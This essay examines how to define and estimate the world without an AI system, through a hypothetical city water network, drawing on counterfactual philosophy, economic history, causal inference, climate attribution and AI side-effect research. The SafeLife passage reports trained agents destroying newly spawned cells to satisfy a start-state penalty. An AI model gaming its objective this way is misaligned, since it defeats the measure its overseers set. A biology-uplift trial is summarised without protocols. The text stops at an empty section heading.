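Philosophers call statements about what would have happened *counterfactuals*, and many judge them by looking at the most similar world in which the supposition is true. David Lewis defended this approach in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). On his account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C.

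Lewis accepted that counterfactuals are vague. Depending on the context, it can be right to say that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but one can't say both at once.

Lewis used an objection to narrow the vagueness for ordinary cases. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so similarity seems to give the wrong answer.

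Lewis replied with a ranking of what counts towards similarity:

1. avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature;
2. making the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly as large as possible;
3. avoiding even small breaches of those laws.

Approximate resemblance comes last and counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the nearest world where Nixon presses the button matches ours until just before he does. Then a "tiny miracle" occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and the usual laws hold afterwards. Another tiny miracle could stop the missiles, but his fingerprints would still be on the button and the click on a tape, so that world would not match ours exactly. Removing every trace would take a huge miracle.

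Applied to the water network, the ranking determines the date and cause of the AI's absence. The city is the same until just before the vote, when a few neurons fire in one councillor's brain and the council rejects the AI. The people in the city then decide what to do instead. But if the council wanted an AI because it was short of engineers, it is still short of them after the vote, and it may vote again or call another vendor. The nearest world without this AI may therefore be one with a different AI, where the measured loss is 0%.

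Reviewers might object that a council would only refuse an AI if it had plenty of engineers. Lewis calls this reasoning *back-tracking* because it changes the past to fit the supposition. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so perhaps there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis allows such reasoning in special contexts but holds that people normally keep the past fixed. For the water network, back-tracking moves the comparison from a shrinking pool towards a growing one, and so from a loss of 45.5% towards 63.5%. Reviewers could easily do this by accident, since it sounds like a realistic view of how councils behave.

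The ranking helps much less if all AI is missing. Lewis admits that the simple method of combining the actual past with a changed present can't handle suppositions that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". "If there were no AI" is similar in that it names no time. Many groups in several countries have built AI, so no tiny miracle in the recent past would remove it all. Since Lewis puts avoiding widespread miracles first, the nearest world without AI would probably have diverged from ours decades before the city considered automating its pumps, and its water utility might have little in common with the real one.

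Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's analysis fails to keep the past independent of the present in many ordinary irreversible processes. This threatens Lewis's explanation of why we hold the past fixed. Reviewers can still take the simpler approach of stipulating that the past is fixed, as long as they say so in their report.

### Whether anything definite would have happened

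Even a carefully specified world may not have a definite number of engineers. Hájek's 2014 draft *Most Counterfactuals are False* starts with a coin that nobody ever tosses. If the toss is a matter of chance, it isn't true that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, because the circumstances fix only the chance of each.

He thinks the same holds when the chances are very uneven. Suppose that heads has a probability of 0.999999, and that anything at least that probable *would* happen. Then if someone tossed the coin 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, and so would every other toss. But the probability of 100 million heads in a row is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same principle at least one toss would land tails, which is a contradiction. Hájek concludes that no probability short of certainty makes a "would" statement true. According to quantum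 mechanics, there is a tiny chance that a person who jumps won't come down, so "if I jumped, I would come down" is false too, as are most counterfactuals anyone has ever uttered.

Hájek argues against the obvious defence that such freak events happen only in remote worlds. He imagines a coin wired to a doomsday machine that destroys everything if the coin lands tails. The worlds where it lands heads are more like ours, so the similarity account implies that it would land heads, even if the coin is heavily biased towards tails. Lewis could reply that approximate resemblance counts for nothing, but Hájek thinks the word "similarity" then loses its ordinary meaning. In a later article, *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, he also challenges the appeal to "the most" similar worlds.

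A reviewer can accept all this and still report probabilities. Hájek allows that a supposition can fix the chances, and that a false counterfactual can still be reasonable to assert. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek (2014) quotes, holds that conditional probability is the key to how close to certain we are of any conditional. The reviewer can then replace the claim that the pool would have been 81.8 with a forecast that it would probably have been near 82. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure already works this way, since it compares probability distributions.

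Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends the ordinary view by proposing that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. Hájek rejects this proposal in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if the proposal is correct, it wouldn't help a reviewer much, because Stefánsson describes these facts as unobservable.

Hájek's other argument concerns imprecision and would apply even if nothing happened by chance. Probabilities don't answer it. "If I jumped" covers a huge range of jumps, including some that end strangely, and "without the AI" likewise covers every case in the table. A forecaster could use evidence about vendors and councils to give the rival vendor a probability of 30% and the council's refusal 50%. But no evidence shows whether the reviewers meant this AI or all AI, so they have to decide that before anyone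 can calculate a probability.

### America without railroads

Economic historians have tried to describe a whole country without one of its main technologies. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated how much the United States gained from its railroads in 1890. He calculated what it would have cost to move that year's farm shipments by water and wagon, in the same quantities and to the same destinations. He included the cost of cargo lost on the way and of the extra stocks merchants would have needed while the canals were frozen. The difference from the actual cost, which he called the social saving, was about 2.7% of gross national product for agricultural goods. He argued that about 5,000 miles of new canals, along with better country roads, would have reduced it further.

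Fogel therefore specified what was missing, when, and what replaced it. He did not need to say why America had no railroads. He kept the farms and cities of the real 1890, although many had grown up along railway lines. Fogel saw this as a reason to treat his figure as an upper limit, because without railroads, people would have farmed and settled elsewhere.

Critics focused on what Fogel assumed would replace the railroads. His prices for water transport came from a country where railroads carried much of the traffic. If canals had carried it all, they might have become congested, and their owners would have had no railroads to compete with. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck revisited the question with a model of how each county's access to markets affected the value of its land. They estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the total value of farmland by 60%, a loss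 equal to a little over 3% of GNP a year. That is not far from Fogel's total, but they found that new canals could have made up for little of the loss.

Jon Elster raised a more basic objection in *Logic and Society* (1978). Fogel had speculated that without railroads, engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner. To support this, he would need a theory of how inventions come about. But a theory good enough to show that motor vehicles would have come sooner might also show that somebody was bound to invent the railroad, which would rule out the world without railroads he was trying to describe.

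The best reply is that we can assume the starting point without deriving it from the theory. A causal counterfactual changes only the switch, regardless of what normally sets it, and Lewis's tiny miracle does the same. Fogel's main figure similarly avoids the problem, because he repriced one year's freight and didn't need to explain any inventions.

A milder form of Elster's objection applies when the alternative history is long. Suppose that a good theory of the city explains why it adopted an AI: engineers were scarce, the systems were cheap, and neighbouring cities had them. An analyst can set the theory aside once, at the vote, but the same pressures remain at the next step and lead the council back to an AI. To keep the city without one for forty steps, the analyst has to keep setting the theory aside, perhaps dozens of times, and each time the theory supports less of the result.

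### Different people in each world

Derek Parfit also discusses railways in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a child a month or two later, it would have been somebody else. A change in how people live and work affects who meets whom and when they have children. After enough generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the change.

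This leads to what Parfit calls the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a policy gives people in a later century hard lives that are still worth living, and that without the policy those people would never have existed. The policy then seems worse for nobody, although most of us think something is wrong with it.

The problem affects any baseline that compares people one by one, as Dalrymple's do-nothing formula does. Suppose a girl born in the fifteenth year of the water AI falls ill from contaminated water. She doesn't exist in the never-deployed world, so she isn't harmed there, and the formula attributes her illness to the AI. But another child of the same age might have caught the same illness in that world, so the formula can no longer exclude harm that would have happened anyway, as it was meant to. If Dalrymple restricted it to people who exist in both worlds, it would eventually leave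 out every child in the city.

Parfit avoids this problem for worlds with equal numbers of people. He holds that one such world is worse than another if the people in it are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Reviewers can apply this principle with coarse-grained variables, such as the rate of illness among children under five. The staff pool works in the same way because it measures skill without naming engineers. But Parfit's principle doesn't cover worlds with different numbers of people, and he never found a satisfactory one that did. A reliable water supply that attracts young families to a new suburb might well change how many children are born.

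### A duty, and someone else who would have done the same

When people ask whether an AI caused harm, they often fill the gap without noticing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, try to make this step explicit. They start from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. In simplified notation, the harm is

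$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}\big].$$

Here $a$ is the action, $y$ is its outcome, $U$ is how well off the person is, and $\bar a$ is a default action. The outcome $y^*$ is what would have followed from the default, given everything known about the actual case.

Their medical example shows why outcomes alone are not enough. A disease kills half the people who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because it kills them when they would have recovered untreated.

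The default can be an action rather than doing nothing. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would be happier with them, but most people would say she has only failed to benefit him. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, she harms him by keeping the clubs. Her action and his loss are the same in both cases, but the clerk has a duty to hand over the clubs, so handing them over becomes the default. Richens and colleagues provide no general method for choosing a default and leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

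If the water company's contract requires it to keep enough staff to run the network by hand, the default is to fulfil the contract, and the comparison world has a pool of at least 60. The actual pool of 44.6 is then at least 25.7% too small, whatever the retirement rate would have been. Richens and colleagues designed their measure for single actions and put it into an agent's objective, so applying it to a board's forty approvals extends their work.

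Richens and colleagues also examine a case in which someone else would have done the same. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the simple comparison shows no harm. To find the harm Alice does directly, they hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve in fact stole nothing, so in the world they compare against, neither Alice nor Eve takes the clubs and Bob still has them.

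The rival vendor is in Eve's position. The overall loss to the city's pool from hiring this vendor is 0%, because the rival would have had the same effect. That figure is relevant to whether the council chose the wrong vendor. If the reviewers hold fixed that the rival never got the contract, the direct loss is 45.5%, which is relevant to what this AI did to the staff.

The causal structure can't always show which of the two to use. Richens and colleagues give two cases whose causal models are identical apart from the labels. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob before a better thief can take $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. People tend to say that the thief harmed Bob but that Alice didn't, because she acted only to prevent something worse. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the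 theft and the overall harm for the shooting. The council could cite the shooting case if it had hired its vendor specifically to keep out a rival whose AI would have cut the pool to 30, but not if it had never heard of the rival.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern replace the default action with a default level of well-being. An action counts as harmful only if it causes an outcome below that level. Richens and colleagues object that, under this definition, people can be blamed for deaths they couldn't have prevented. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, another sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. They say the definition still counts the officer's decision as harmful. The two definitions use different defaults,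 but both require someone to choose one.

### Using several baselines

Government economists face a milder version of this problem whenever they assess a new rule. EPA (2024), the third edition of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation. The guidelines distinguish this forecast from a description of current conditions.

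Analysts usually need only one baseline. The previous guidelines, EPA (2010), called for several when it was "impossible" to give a single reasonable description of the world without the rule. The current edition calls for several even when such a description is only "difficult to identify". Its example is the 2019 repeal of a federal rule that defined which waters the government protects. Nobody knew how many states would keep regulating their waters to the old standard. Since their decisions would greatly change both the costs avoided and the benefits lost, the agency used several baselines to show the range.

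Some of EPA's advice applies directly to the water network. If an industry is certain to face the same kind of regulation from another source, such as a court order, the baseline should include that regulation. By the same reasoning, if the city would certainly have hired a rival vendor, the no-AI world should include that vendor, and the measured loss is 0%. Analysts also commonly assume that everyone obeys existing rules, even when some don't, which is like assuming that the clerk hands over the clubs. When the level of compliance is unknown and makes a large difference, EPA advises comparing the new rule against two baselines, one with full compliance and one with partial compliance.

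The guidelines warn against using too many baselines, because readers may confuse them. They also tell analysts to use the same assumptions for costs and benefits, and never to combine results from different baselines. A water vendor would have a reason to combine them. It could credit its AI with preventing the outages that a network run by hand would have suffered, then put the loss of skills at 0% because a rival would have caused it anyway. The city gained a steadier supply and lost 45.5% of its pool compared with running the network by hand, but it neither gained nor lost anything compared with hiring the rival, whose AI had the same effects.

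## Whether a model could compute the no-AI world

Suppose the reviewers have chosen a comparison world in which the council voted against the water AI, no rival vendor supplied one instead, and everyone else kept whatever AI they had. The remaining question is whether a model of the city could calculate how many people in that world would be able to run the network by hand at step 40.

In a gridworld, the no-AI world is easy to calculate and requires no estimation, because the researcher wrote the rules and saved the starting map. The researcher runs the same rules from that map for the same number of steps without the agent, then compares the results.

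### When the same start leads to different worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) did this in a more changeable world. Its test levels are 26-by-26 grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An empty cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, and along the way it can destroy green patterns that don't affect its score. Some levels also contain spawners, which randomly create living cells next to themselves.

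A spawner adds randomness to the map, so two runs from the same start soon differ and there is no single no-agent state. Even without randomness, only someone who knows the start exactly can determine the no-agent state of a chaotic map. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare distributions. After the agent has finished, they let the map run for 1,000 more steps and record how often each type of cell occupies each square. They do the same for a run without the agent. The side-effect score is the earth-mover distance between the two records, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one into the other if they were heaps of earth. Shifting a pattern slightly adds little to the score, while destroying it adds as much as moving it a very long way.

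This method has a noise floor because two runs without any agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells, although the difference shrinks as the number of sampled states grows. A score near 0.1 on the random patterns, which are yellow, therefore means no detectable effect. Agents trained only to earn points scored 0.09 on these patterns. On the green patterns, where a harmless agent would score 0, they scored between 0.27 and 0.35 in the building and removal tasks.

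Scoring agents against a no-agent run also showed that the starting state was a bad baseline. On levels with spawners and red patterns to remove, Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a penalty for departing from the starting state. Even a mild penalty raised the score on the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents interfered by destroying newly spawned life to bring the map closer to how it began.

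Wainwright and Eckersley intend the score for testing agents, not training them, and a reviewer would use it in much the same way. But a reviewer doesn't have the city's rules or a copy of the city from the first day. The sampling also relies on the map being roughly ergodic, meaning that one long run passes through the same mix of states as many separate runs. SafeLife patterns settle or regrow well within 1,000 steps, but a suburb can stand for a century after somebody decides to build it. A modeller would therefore have to simulate the city's whole history many times.

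Describing the city by a few broad variables helps, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the underlying world is still just as sensitive to small disturbances, and that the effects of those disturbances can show up in broad variables too. They give the weather as an example.

### Recovering what happened to one city

Many simulated histories would show what tends to happen to a city like this one without the AI, but the reviewers want to know what would have happened to their own city, given everything that did happen to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats these as different kinds of question. His "ladder" runs from what we can expect on seeing something, to what will happen if we do something, to what would have happened if we had acted differently. Experiments answer questions of the second kind. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, information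 from one rung almost always leaves questions on higher rungs open.

For example, in a trial of the two treatments that Richens and colleagues describe, patients would survive at the same rate on both. The trial couldn't show that one treatment kills people who would have recovered without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps, which *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states as follows:

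1. **Abduction**: infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. **Action**: change the cause and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. **Prediction**: run the changed model under the inferred conditions.

Without abduction, the procedure answers only the question about doing. To see the difference, suppose that the following model describes the water staff at step 40:

$$\text{pool} = 100 \times 0.995^{40} \times \left(\frac{0.98}{0.995}\right)^{n} \times u.$$

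Here $n$ is the number of approved changes, and $u$ stands for everything else that affected the staff, with 1 as its normal value. Forty changes should leave a pool of 44.6. Suppose the utility counts only 42.0 because a neighbouring town hired some of its engineers. Abduction then gives a $u$ of 42.0/44.6, or about 0.94. Action sets $n$ to 0, and prediction gives a no-AI pool of about 77. Skipping abduction would give 81.8, the figure for a typical city, which is too high for one that lost engineers to its neighbour.

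The answer still depends on how the hiring worked. If the neighbour took a fixed 2.6 people's worth of skill instead of 6% of the pool, the no-AI pool is about 79. If the engineers left only because automation had made their jobs dull, they would have stayed in the no-AI world and the pool is 81.8. All three accounts fit the count of 42.0 exactly, but they put the AI's effect at 45.5%, 47.0% and 48.7%. In the last account, the loss of engineers isn't a background condition, because the AI caused it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that the standard method assumes the same background conditions in both worlds, so the modeller has to work out which events count as background conditions.

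The philosopher Tim Maudlin has questioned whether the line between doing and imagining is justified. According to *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), Pearl replied that a diagram of what affects what, plus ordinary observations, is enough to predict the effect of an intervention, but a counterfactual typically requires the full causal laws. The paper objects that nobody has established exactly which counterfactuals need those laws. That is a fair criticism of the general claim, but it doesn't help with the water staff, because the three accounts agree about everything the utility has observed. When the laws are uncertain, *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) recommends calculating the range of answers that the data allow.

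### How the range widens

Suppose the city knows only that its staff pool would have shrunk by between 0% and 1% per step without the AI. This rate is constant, and the city counts its actual pool exactly.

| Steps | Actual pool | No-AI pool | AI's measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 99.0 to 100 | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| 4 | 92.2 | 96.1 to 100 | 4.0% to 7.8% |
| 20 | 66.8 | 81.8 to 100 | 18% to 33% |
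| 40 | 44.6 | 66.9 to 100 | 33% to 55% |

The range widens from less than 4 percentage points after four steps to 22 after forty. The effect grows too, so at step 40 the reviewers can still be sure that the city lost at least a third of its pool because of the AI. But this is a favourable case, with one unknown and a simple formula.

Running the model more times wouldn't narrow the range of 33% to 55%, because the model may have the same wrong rate at every step, and then every run would contain the same error. Repeated runs average out chance variation, as they do in SafeLife. If the rate instead varied at random between 0% and 1% from step to step, high and low rates would mostly cancel out, and the measured effect at step 40 would fall between 43.5% and 47.4% in 19 runs out of 20.

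### The climate without human emissions

Climate scientists have the most experience of simulating a world that never existed. Attribution studies estimate how far human emissions changed the likelihood or severity of a particular event. According to *Attributing extreme weather to climate change*, from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, researchers run one simulation of today's climate and another without the human influence on factors such as greenhouse gases. They compare how often the event occurs in each. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) uses a standard pair of experiments, one with both human and natural influences and one with only natural influences.

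The summer of 2026 was provisionally the UK's warmest on record, with a mean temperature of 16.5°C. The Met Office's *Summer 2026 provisionally hottest on record for the UK* (2026) reports a rapid study based on two large sets of simulations. In the present climate, a summer that hot is expected about once every nine years. Without human influence on greenhouse gases, the estimate is once every 1,148 years, so climate change made it around 130 times more likely. The Met Office warns that the estimate for such a rare event is very uncertain. It is much more confident that the summer would have been exceptionally unlikely without human influence than that the factor is 130.

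Nobody can directly check the simulation of a climate without emissions, because that climate is inherently unobservable, as *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) notes. But researchers can check whether their models reproduce the changes measured in the real climate. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) did this for a January 2026 heatwave, and concluded that climate change had made the heat about 1.6°C hotter and about five times as likely. The models showed systematically smaller changes than the observations did, so the group called the increase in likelihood a probable underestimate. A single model without observations couldn't have shown the probable direction of the error.

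The method works better for some kinds of weather than for others. The US National Academies' assessment *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports the most confidence in results about extreme heat and cold. It reports the least where records are limited or where events depend on small-scale processes that global models don't capture well, such as those in thunderstorms and tornadoes.

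Most of these studies examine a type of event. Shapland, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change*, came closer to Pearl's question by rerunning one real heatwave, in western Canada in June 2021. They used a weather forecasting model that meteorologists routinely test against the actual weather. They started the model from the actual state of the atmosphere a few days before the heatwave, then changed the ocean and the carbon dioxide level to what they would have been without human influence. They attribute between 11% and 15% of the heat deaths to climate change, depending on how much of the actual weather they kept.

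The earlier the runs began, the less of the heatwave they kept. In runs started three days ahead, most of the simulations with today's climate reproduced the estimated death toll. In runs started 11 days ahead, the atmosphere had time to develop in many different ways, most of them less extreme, so the simulations retained little of that heatwave. The water reviewers' no-AI world would need to branch off forty steps ago. They might still be able to predict averages, as climate models do long after the weather has become unpredictable, but only if the rules behind the averages stay the same.

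### When people respond to the change

A climate model can use the same rules to simulate a world without emissions, because air obeys the same physics either way. Scientists have also measured how much carbon dioxide to remove from the simulation. Someone modelling a city without the AI could count the AI's approved changes, but no physical law connects those changes to an apprentice's decision to train as an electrician rather than in another trade.

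The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, explains why past data may not fill this gap. Economists would measure how people behaved under one policy and use the result to forecast how they would behave under another. But people act partly on what they expect a policy to be, so changing the policy can change the behaviour the economists measured.

It applies even to the departure rate that the city can measure by pausing new changes for a step, because the engineers would know that automation was about to resume. If the council had rejected the AI, the engineers would have had better prospects, and more of them might have stayed. A rate measured during the pause may therefore be accurate for the pause but wrong for the no-AI world.

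Economists responded to the critique by modelling what people want and the limits they face, hoping that these change less than behaviour does. This would partly help with the water staff. Engineers age at the same speed in both worlds, so their ages are a good guide to how many would have retired, but they are much less useful for estimating how many young people would have wanted the job.

Climate research has a similar weakness when it estimates effects on people rather than temperature. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) estimated that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities between June and August 2026. To estimate how many would have died without human-caused warming, they subtracted that warming from each city's recorded temperatures and recalculated the deaths. They attributed 65%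 of the deaths (range 53% to 73%) to human-caused warming.

The calculation relies on curves that link temperature to deaths, which the researchers fitted to data from 2000 to 2019. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the curves miss any later adaptation to heat. The researchers also use the same curves with and without the warming. Europeans in a cooler world might have bought fewer air conditioners and been less used to heat, so a moderately hot day would have killed more of them. The published range covers uncertainty about the warming and the fitted curves but not this possibility. Using the same curves seems reasonable for a single summer in a familiar climate, but it would be much less reasonable for a city that had spent ten years training and hiring people differently.

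### Simulated people

Language models might supply the missing behaviour. A researcher can give a model the age, job and prospects of an invented engineer, ask whether she would leave, and repeat this for a whole workforce. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a system that simulates populations this way and can run paired branches of the same society, one with a change and one without. The reviewers need a comparison like this, but the paper describes the difference between the branches as a contrast inside the simulation, under the model's assumptions, and says that claims about real causes need outside validation.

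The evidence is mixed. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) cites research in which language models predicted the overall results of survey experiments, but also studies in which seemingly minor design choices changed the outcome of a simulation. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) discusses a finding that predictions correlated strongly with the effects researchers had measured in people, but systematically overestimated their size. A simulator with that flaw might still help the water reviewers choose between a training scheme and another automated station, since they only need to know which does more for the staff. They couldn't use it to determine whether the AI had shrunk the city's pool by 33% or 55%.

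Matching the real world isn't enough either, because a simulation can reach the correct outcome through the wrong mechanism, as *Bias Cascade* (2026) warns. Suppose two simulators both produce the actual pool of 44.6 at step 40. In one, the staff lose practice because the AI does their work, and in the other, the workforce is ageing. Without the AI, the first will produce a much larger pool than the second, but since both match the actual count, that count can't show which is right. *Bias Cascade* also discusses models whose knowledge of society agrees with people's but which still fail to reproduce the group effects found in experiments.

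*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", because many studies check only whether human raters find the output plausible or whether overall statistics look right. Plausibility is a particularly weak test for a no-AI city, which no rater has seen. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing simulated groups with published human experiments to check whether the results are equivalent, not just whether they look similar. This could show that a simulator predicts people's behaviour well in an hour-long experiment. To test whether it can also predict ten years of a city's hiring, researchers would need records of comparable length.

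*SocioVerse2* notes that people simulated by a language model inherit the biases of its training text. Much recent text comes from people who already live and work with AI, so a simulated engineer in the no-AI city might behave like someone who expects their job to be automated.

### A model that carries its own ignorance

All these models could be wrong in ways their users don't notice. In his 2022 draft, davidad proposes a world-model that shows how much it leaves open. People would review it piece by piece, as programmers review code, and a record would show which stakeholders had checked each part and where they had agreed to disagree. If the water vendor's economists thought the pool would have shrunk by 1% per step anyway, and the engineers' union thought it wouldn't have shrunk at all, the model could include both views.

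It would use *credal sets* to do this. An ordinary forecast uses one probability distribution, so a modeller who has no idea which side is right might give each a 50% chance. A credal set contains many distributions, and any mixture of two members is also a member. In the water example, one member would use a rate of 0%, another 1%, and others every rate in between. The model then outputs a range of 33% to 55% for the AI's effect at step 40, without implying that the middle of the range is likelier than the ends.

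davidad wants the set mainly for testing plans. A policy would pass only if it did well enough under every distribution in the set. The status-quo report would presumably use the same model, although the draft doesn't spell this out. Either use needs a set of the right size. If it is too small, it may not contain anything close to the real world, and the guarantee means little. If it is too large, almost every plan fails under some member.

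A commenter on the draft, summarising this part of the plan, calls it a "key hope" that the set will allow workable policies and still rule out dangerous ones. The commenter told davidad that much of the plan depends on this step, and that a small toy example should show the idea working if it is sound. The commenter reports that davidad agreed and had such an example on his list. Another commenter found the whole plan too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds far simpler than ours, which davidad also accepted. A water network would be a reasonable place to start.

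Even there, whether the range is useful depends on the question. Suppose the city's contract makes the vendor pay for retraining if the AI has cut the pool by more than 30%. The loss is above 30% for every member of the set, so the vendor pays. If the threshold is 40%, the members give different answers, because the loss exceeds 40% only at rates below about 0.74% per step. And if the reviewers decide, based on the Lucas critique, that they can't rule out a rate of 2%, since young people may have been leaving the trade anyway, the range becomes 0% to 55% and no longer shows that the AI did any harm.

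A single forecast of 45.5% would have hidden all this, so the range is an improvement. But when the range includes the contract's limit, the model can't settle the dispute. With a limit of 40% and a range of 33% to 55%, neither side can prove whether the vendor has to pay the city, so whichever side has to prove its case loses.

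## Whether the no-AI world can be learned from people who do without AI

Reviewers could look for people who don't have the AI and measure them, instead of modelling a city without it. If a neighbouring town never automated its water network, reviewers can count its staff without having to guess how its apprentices would have behaved.

The most reliable comparison uses a randomised control group. Researchers randomly choose who gets the AI, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and a large later difference is probably due to the AI. A long-term holdout continues such a comparison after launch. For example, a software company might give a new feature to 99% of its users and withhold it from a random 1% for a year, to detect effects that build up slowly.

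When only one place has adopted something and nobody drew lots, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places that didn't adopt it:

$$\text{effect}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}.$$

Here $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome in the adopting place at time $t$, and $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in each of the others. The weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1. Researchers choose them so that the weighted mix of other places closely matches the adopting place before the change, then compare the two afterwards. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the method in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) to study California's 1988 tobacco control programme. Their synthetic California was about a third Utah, with the rest from Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales per person were about 26 packs lower in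 California than in the synthetic version. The method needs places that haven't made a similar change, so the researchers had to leave out states that had started large tobacco programmes of their own or sharply raised cigarette taxes, which left 38 to choose from.

### When the AI also changes life for people without it

All three methods assume that the AI doesn't affect the people who lack it. An effect on them is called a spillover. Let $Y(a, s)$ be the staff pool of a town, where $a$ is 1 if the town has the AI and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is the share of other towns that have it. The full difference from a world without the AI then has two parts:

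$$Y(1,s) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(1,s) - Y(0,s)\big] + \big[Y(0,s) - Y(0,0)\big].$$

A control group measures only the first bracket, the effect of having access when many others have it too. The second bracket, the spillover, is close to zero when hardly anyone uses the AI and can become large once most towns do.

Suppose most towns automate their water networks and one does not. The technical college closes its course for water engineers because too few apprentices enrol, and manufacturers stop making spare parts for hand-operated pumps. The regulator tightens its limit on outages to what automated networks can achieve, so the town has to spend its training budget on new equipment. By step 40 its pool might be 65, compared with 81.8 if nobody had deployed the AI. The automated city's pool of 44.6 would then be 31.4% below this town's, but 45.5% below the 81.8 expected without the AI.

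The error can also go the other way. If automation elsewhere lowers the wages of water engineers, the town can afford to hire more of them, and its pool might be 90. The measured loss is then 50.4%. In both cases, the measured loss is that of going without the AI in a world the AI has changed.

Researchers can measure some spillovers by varying how many people get access. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), a trial of job-search help for young people in France. They randomly chose what share of job seekers would be offered help in each of 235 local areas, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. Those offered help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who weren't. A comparison with an ordinary control group would have overstated the benefit, because the group would have included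 these displaced job seekers. The same design could detect a water AI's effect on neighbouring towns, but not its effect on national law or on which textbooks publishers keep in print, because those effects reach every area.

### An internet-only group in a laboratory

Spillovers matter less in a short trial of what individuals can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

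The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed it, a difference well within chance. More of the people with the models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this could also have been chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

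So the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old.

The trial excluded AI about as well as one can expect. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and only four people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools. But everyone had taken a four-hour class in using language models before random assignment, and some of the web pages they read may have been written with AI. The internet group used the 2025 internet without chatbots, which differs from the 2021 tools in OpenAI's threshold. A repeat in 2035 would recruit novices who had learned school science with AI, and a firewall could not undo the effects of that earlier use.

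The trial also suggests that people are poor judges of what they are missing. Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while the group that had the models became less convinced that the models helped.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

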